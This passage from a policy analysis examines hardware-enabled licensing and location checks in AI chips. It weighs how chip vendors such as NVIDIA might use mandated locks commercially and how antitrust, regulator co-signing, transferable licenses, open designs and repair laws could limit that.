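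A vendor that must build a lock by law can also use it commercially at little extra cost, but building one voluntarily would not have cost much either. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million and of the firmware for location checks at under $1 million. A vendor that expected license fees to be profitable would hardly have been deterred by a cost of less than 0.2% of its design budget.

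*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a strong form of physical protection, sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure that rival countries could trust. It gives an example in which the security adds 5% to the chip's cost, or 10% if two blocs of countries each supply a full set of components. For a $30,000 chip, that would be $1,500 to $3,000, or $1.5 billion to $3 billion for a million chips.

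No vendor would spend that much to collect fees from data centers that mostly obey their contracts anyway. Aarne and Petrie note that companies usually design commercial security for weaker attackers and rush testing to release chips before their competitors. A mandate could therefore give vendors a much stronger lock than they would have paid to develop on their own.

### Why vendors haven't done it already

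NVIDIA signs its chips' firmware, so it could have required weekly licenses years ago. The most likely reason it hasn't is fear of losing customers, and a governance feature would make commercial control more likely only if it weakened that fear.

The chipmakers' trade association opposed the Chip Security Act, which is fairly good evidence that vendors expect the bill, as it stands, to hurt them more than it helps them. It is weaker evidence about operating licenses, which the bill doesn't require. A company can also lobby against a rule and still exploit it afterwards.

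NVIDIA has also opposed remote shutdown. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*). He argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. The comparison fits a commercial lock even better than a government one, because the dealer holds the remote.

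Reber made an exception for optional software under the user's control. NVIDIA's monitoring software began as an opt-in service but is no longer optional for non-US neoclouds. But the software can't stop a chip, so NVIDIA has kept its word about kill switches.

NVIDIA also had commercial reasons to make the statement when it did. In July 2025, according to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, and the US Congress was considering location tracking. Reber's post served both to reassure foreign buyers and to lobby American lawmakers. These motives don't make the statement insincere, but customers would be safer if their purchase contracts included the same promise.

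Petrie suggests that vendors might adopt licensing voluntarily if governments then let them sell chips to customers whom export controls now exclude. The profit on those sales could far exceed any renewal fee, and a vendor would risk losing it if its licensing system got a reputation for extortion.

### Which customers can protect themselves?

The largest buyers don't depend entirely on NVIDIA. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Google's are good enough that Anthropic announced plans in October 2025 to use up to a million of them. A company with that kind of alternative can demand a contract that guarantees free license renewals for the life of the chip, and would probably get one.

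Smaller customers would benefit only if the vendor gave every customer the same terms. AMD's processor lock is a discouraging precedent, since large buyers accepted it for security and it mostly hurt the people who later bought the processors secondhand.

NVIDIA's new monitoring requirement also applies to small foreign cloud companies (neoclouds) but not to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Smuggling is a reasonable explanation, since these companies are harder to vet than Amazon. Stan reports that in 2026 US prosecutors charged senior employees of Super Micro, a server maker, with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA servers into China. But neoclouds are also the least able to refuse the requirement because they have little bargaining power.

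CSIS argues that foreign customers can also protect themselves by buying from countries that don't put controls in their chips. It cites the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about US control through its software. It also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, when European and Asian companies advertised alternatives without a US government back door. It expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to attract buyers in the same way.

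This may well happen in the long run, but those buyers don't have a good alternative yet. A new competitor would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design alone, and then persuade customers to move their software from CUDA. China's Huawei makes AI chips, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using them could breach US export controls.

Suspicion can cost a vendor sales, and China may be an example. Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers in late 2025, but it also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers and might have imposed the ban whatever NVIDIA put in its chips.

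Vipra predicts, much as CSIS does, that controls will push other countries to develop their own chips. If so, vendors couldn't exploit foreign customers for long, which somewhat weakens the warning about commercial control. Vipra replies that even controls that failed in their original purpose would leave companies with more power over hardware. That is most plausible for American customers, because they would find it hardest to buy Chinese chips.

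Vipra also doubts that volunteers could resist hardware controls, because making chips costs so much. Linux developers did force Intel to give up its veto over which programs could use SGX, but they had that power because Intel wanted its driver included in Linux. NVIDIA distributes its main driver separately, so Linux developers can't block it.

### Would competition authorities step in?

NVIDIA is the world's most valuable company, and its gross margin was 75% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At that margin, a product that sells for $30,000 costs about $7,500 to produce, not counting research and other overheads. Some of the margin came from a shortage of chips, but a company with close rivals would find it hard to keep a margin that high.

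The US Justice Department has been investigating NVIDIA since Joe Biden was president. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the investigation covers NVIDIA's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it has pressured buyers. The department is also asking whether NVIDIA could use Hugging Face, a site where developers share open AI models, to hurt its rivals, and whether it arranged its $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq as a license, plus the hiring of Groq's top executives, to avoid a merger review.

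French officials raided NVIDIA's local offices in September 2023. The next year, France's competition authority warned that the AI industry depended heavily on CUDA. In July 2026 its chief investigator said the case was nearly finished but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority doesn't appear to have announced a decision since.

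The European Commission has done less. In December 2024 it unconditionally approved NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among users. It doesn't appear to have opened a formal antitrust case against NVIDIA since.

China has gone furthest. When it approved NVIDIA's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required NVIDIA to supply Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and to keep its products compatible with competitors'. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator provisionally found that NVIDIA had broken these conditions and antitrust law. By early December 2026 it had not announced a final finding, and the conditions still applied, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

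NVIDIA has told investors that the findings arose because it obeyed US export controls and sold weaker chips in China, as The Jerusalem Post also reports. The security defense is most convincing here because NVIDIA had no choice. But this also means that a vendor could breach one country's competition law by using a governance feature to obey another country's security law, even if the vendor gained nothing from it.

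None of these inquiries seems to concern license checks or location data. They matter mainly because a company under investigation for pressuring buyers has reason to be wary of new ways to do it. But the French case has taken more than three years, and if an authority began investigating only after customers complained about renewal fees, many of the chips would probably be near the end of their lives by the time it finished.

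### Letting a regulator decide on licenses

Petrie thinks a regulator should decide who gets a license, because chipmakers have a conflict of interest. His example is a chipmaker that approves too many customers because refusals are bad publicity. The same remedy works against a chipmaker that refuses customers for commercial reasons, because if only the regulator can sign a license, the chipmaker can't sell it or deny it to a customer who owes money.

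If a chipmaker distributed the signed licenses, as Petrie suggests, it could still withhold them from customers. A regulator could cheaply prevent this by also posting every license on a public website. Each license works on only one chip, so anyone who downloaded it couldn't use it on another. Publishing the licenses might reveal how many chips are in use, but it need not reveal who owns them.

The firmware is a bigger problem, because the vendor could add a license check of its own in the next update. The regulator could prevent that by having the chip accept only firmware that both the regulator and the vendor had signed.

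| Who signs the firmware | Who signs the licenses | What the vendor can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor | charge for licenses or refuse them |
| Vendor | Regulator | add a second license check, or remove the regulator's |
| Vendor and regulator | Regulator | stop writing updates |

A second signature from the regulator would be useful only if the regulator had engineers who could find a commercial restriction in NVIDIA's firmware, and if NVIDIA showed them the source code. The review would delay security fixes. Petrie already recommends that outside auditors review the licensing firmware, because chipmakers might want to build it cheaply, and those auditors could also look for commercial restrictions.

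Even with joint signing, a vendor could stop updating old chips that need recent firmware to get a license. To prevent those chips from losing access to licenses, the regulator would have to keep issuing licenses for old firmware or require vendors to support each chip for a set number of years. It could also ask vendors to deposit their source code with a third party, who could take over the updates if a vendor stopped.

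### Several signatures and a guaranteed minimum

The three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees goes further than Petrie's design. It proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a separate guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could enforce a set of rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of countries. The processor might also have to install an update about every three months, and would block the chip if it didn't. The engineering part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a processor that accepts only updates approved by chosen parties.

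If every party must approve a change to the rules, no government can tighten them alone, and adding parties makes an abusive change harder to pass. But if the chip also needs regular approvals to keep running, any party can stop it by withholding one, so each added party is another that could abuse that power.

Requiring signatures from only a majority of regulators keeps any one of them from blocking a good application alone. Petrie mentions having two-thirds of the regulators sign each license, mainly to protect against a stolen key. Suppose there are three regulators, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing an application, independently of the others. About 14% of good applications would fail if all three had to sign, but fewer than 1% would fail if any two were enough. A vendor could then be one of the three without being able to extort customers by withholding its signature.

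Aarne and Petrie also propose a baseline set of rules to serve as a fallback and a "Bill of Rights", under which small clusters, for example, could always run freely. This would protect a university with 50 chips if a regulator stopped issuing licenses, but it would do little for a company with 10,000 chips, and a vendor would make most of its money from customers of that size. A vendor could also use the size threshold to segment the market, as it could with any limit on linking chips.

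### Do these safeguards bind the vendor?

Aarne and Petrie mostly ask how governments that distrust each other could rely on the same chip, and how to stop one of them from abusing the system. Their safeguards control who may change the rules in the guarantee processor. But the vendor writes the driver and separate firmware for the AI chip beside it.

A vendor could leave the guarantee processor unchanged and put a subscription check in the GPU's own firmware. The processor would correctly report that the chip was following the agreed rules, even while the chip ran at half speed because the owner hadn't paid. The promise that small clusters may always run would not prevent this if it only stopped the guarantee processor from shutting them down.

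The guarantee processor could also reject any GPU firmware that the agreed parties had not approved, because it handles all the data going to and from the chip. The parties would then have to review the vendor's most closely guarded code, which vendors would resist, and every bug fix could be delayed while a small committee reviewed it. They could reduce the work by reviewing only the parts of the firmware that can halt or slow the chip, but a vendor determined to hide a restriction would put it elsewhere in the firmware.

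Aarne and Petrie consider having rival blocs build the enclosures for each other's chips, but reject the same arrangement for the guarantee processor. The bloc that designed it might leave a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips. A customer has the same reason to worry about a vendor that designs the guarantee processor.

One proposed design uses two guarantee processors from different makers and locks the device if their outputs disagree. This would catch a vendor that secretly tried to loosen the rules, but a vendor could still stop a customer's chip just by making its own processor give a different output.

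### Legal limits on purpose

A law could forbid vendors from using a required feature for anything except the public purpose it was meant to serve. It might list the only grounds for refusing a license, limit any charge to the cost of issuing it, and make the vendor give written reasons for each refusal. Congress set limits of this kind on the copy protection it required in video recorders.

The law would need to cover data as well as licenses. Under US telephone law, a carrier that receives confidential information from another carrier to provide a service may not use it for its own marketing. A similar rule for chips would let NVIDIA check where a neocloud's GPUs are, but forbid it to share the location data with its sales staff or with a competing neocloud in which it owns a stake.

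This would stop open abuse, such as a price list for renewals. Hidden abuse is harder to prove because customers rarely learn why a salesperson refused them a discount. The law would therefore have to require separate staff for compliance and sales, with records that a regulator could inspect. NVIDIA has just announced a chief compliance officer, who will report to its chief executive and board. That officer could enforce the separation if the law required it.

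The penalty also has to be large enough to deter vendors. A company that broke the rules on the video lock owed at most $2,500 in damages per device, unless it repeated the offense. A vendor that could collect $6,000 a year per chip would be willing to pay that.

A law that only limits what the required lock can be used for would still let vendors voluntarily add a second lock without that limit. When EU law took away part of Apple's control over apps, Apple introduced a new fee. Congress could instead ban any mechanism that stops or slows a chip after an outright sale, unless the law requires it or the customer has agreed to it separately. That ban would also cover legitimate subscriptions, so it would need an exception for customers who paid less upfront in exchange for paying by use.

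### Licenses that stay with the chip

A right to transfer licenses would stop a vendor from making used chips worthless. Transfer would be technically easy in Petrie's design because each license is tied to a chip rather than its owner. The chip works for whoever has it until the license expires, but the new owner still has to get the next one.

The regulator can't simply approve every buyer, because smugglers also buy used chips. It could instead promise a decision within a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, and keep the chip licensed until then as long as it hasn't left the country. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a month's delay that keeps 1,000 of them from running would cost a reseller $1.44 million.

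Even if an operating license were transferable, the vendor could still discourage resale. It could refuse warranty service to a second owner, charge to transfer a software subscription, or tie a chip to one brand of server by blowing fuses, as AMD's processors do. To protect resale, a right to transfer the license would have to cover whatever else a buyer needs for the chip to work as it did before the sale. Such a right would reduce what vendors earn from new chips, and they might respond by leasing more chips instead of selling them.

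### Open designs

Aarne and Petrie suggest building the security parts of the chip from nonprofit projects' open designs, which anyone can inspect. Their examples include OpenTitan and Caliptra, which provide the small processor that checks a device's firmware at start-up. NVIDIA co-founded Caliptra with AMD, Google and Microsoft, so vendors don't object to open designs in principle.

An open design makes it harder to hide a commercial check in the security processor. It should also help competition, because a small chipmaker could use it instead of spending years developing its own. Aarne and Petrie note that a vendor's existing security system may be so closely tied to the rest of its chip that other makers couldn't easily copy it. If so, a mandate based on NVIDIA's system would favor NVIDIA.

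Owners may be able to read an open design but not change it. The source code of NVIDIA's monitoring agent is public, but the chip signs its integrity report with certificates that trace back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's own service then compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The company could start failing a configuration it disliked without changing the published code. To prevent this, customers would need a second verifier with its own reference values, and regulators and cloud customers would have to accept its results.

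Someone also has to confirm that the chips delivered match the published design, which a data center can't do by looking at them. Laboratories could take apart a random sample, but they couldn't examine firmware that the vendor hasn't released yet. Before any of this, someone would have to test whether such features are practical and secure, and CSIS would give that job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

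### A repair law for data centers

A rule modeled on Oregon's ban on parts pairing could prohibit certain effects of a software lock, whatever the vendor's purpose. A vendor could keep a chip's identity check but could not use it to block a working replacement, reduce performance or shut out another company's equipment. An owner would only have to prove that the chip got slower after an independent repair, which is much easier than proving what the vendor intended. Legislators would have to extend the rule to business equipment, because most repair laws exclude data centers.

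The order against Deere also requires the company to help independent repairers. Under a similar rule, chip vendors would have to give repairers the tools to add a replacement chip to a cluster without an internet connection, on the same terms as the vendors' own technicians. This would address a vendor charging to approve each replacement. It wouldn't affect renewal fees or higher prices for customers who train large models, since neither involves repair.

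A ban would conflict with real security needs in the most heavily protected chips. The *Technical Options* report describes an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when it detects tampering, even if the person opening it is only trying to repair it. A law that required vendors to let anybody open the enclosure would defeat its purpose. Legislators could instead treat the whole sealed unit as a single part, which an independent shop may replace but not open. The owner would then have to buy a new unit from the vendor whenever something inside it failed, at whatever price the vendor chose.
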